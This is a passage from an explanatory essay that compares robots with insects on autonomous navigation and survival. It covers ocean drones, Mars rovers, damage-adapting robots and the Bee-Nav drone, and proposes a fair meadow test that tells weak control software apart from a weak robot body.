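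In 2019 an ocean drone built by Saildrone sailed around Antarctica in 196 days. People on shore set its route. The Mars rover Perseverance landed in 2021 and has driven long distances by itself on a planet where nobody can repair it, but a large team on Earth decides where it goes.

A robot can also learn to cope with damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot in several ways, including breaking a leg, and it found a new way to walk in less than two minutes. It tried a few gaits from a catalogue of thousands, prepared in advance by a simulation, until one worked. This was a reasonable approach, since bees also start with prepared solutions, which they inherit.

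Engineers have therefore achieved almost every item on the list separately, but none of the machines described here combines them all. A referee of the Bee-Nav paper said that lasting, widespread use of largely autonomous robots has been "extremely limited" over the past few decades. The referee's exceptions were warehouse robots and possibly driverless taxis, both of which depend on people for power and repairs.

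A bee has help too. It spends its nights in a hive that other bees built and keep warm, and it can live on food they collected. A fair test should therefore allow a robot a shelter and a charger. The robot would still have to learn the surroundings, decide when to go out, and get back before its battery runs out, all on its own.

### Telling a poor brain from a poor body

When a robot fails, researchers can find out why by keeping its body and changing what controls it. In Butter-Bench, people drove the same robot with the same tools and did far better than the models, so the robot's wheels and camera weren't to blame. The human pilots in Abu Dhabi also flew drones from video, and Kim could recover from mistakes that ended the autonomous drone's race, which points to a weakness in that drone's control.

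Insect-sized robots fail for the opposite reason. Their bodies can't carry the power source and computer they need, but they fly well when a wire supplies the power and an outside computer controls them. Without the wire, a robot would fall even if the world's best pilot were controlling it, so we can't judge from its failure to survive outdoors whether AI is as clever as a fly.

The Bee-Nav drone has weaknesses in both sensing and control. Wind tilted its camera and the sun's glare hid landmarks, which better sensors might fix. Its control system also had no way to search for home after missing it, or to detect that a landmark had gone and relearn the area. Ou and colleagues describe fairly simple ways to add both abilities.

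The best test of the insect claim would therefore use a drone with a body good enough for the job. Researchers could put it and a charging shelter in a meadow that nobody had mapped, give it the task of finding and revisiting coloured targets that move every few days, and leave it alone for a week. A person could then fly the same drone remotely, seeing only its camera feed. If the person succeeded and the drone's own program didn't, the failure would be due to the program.
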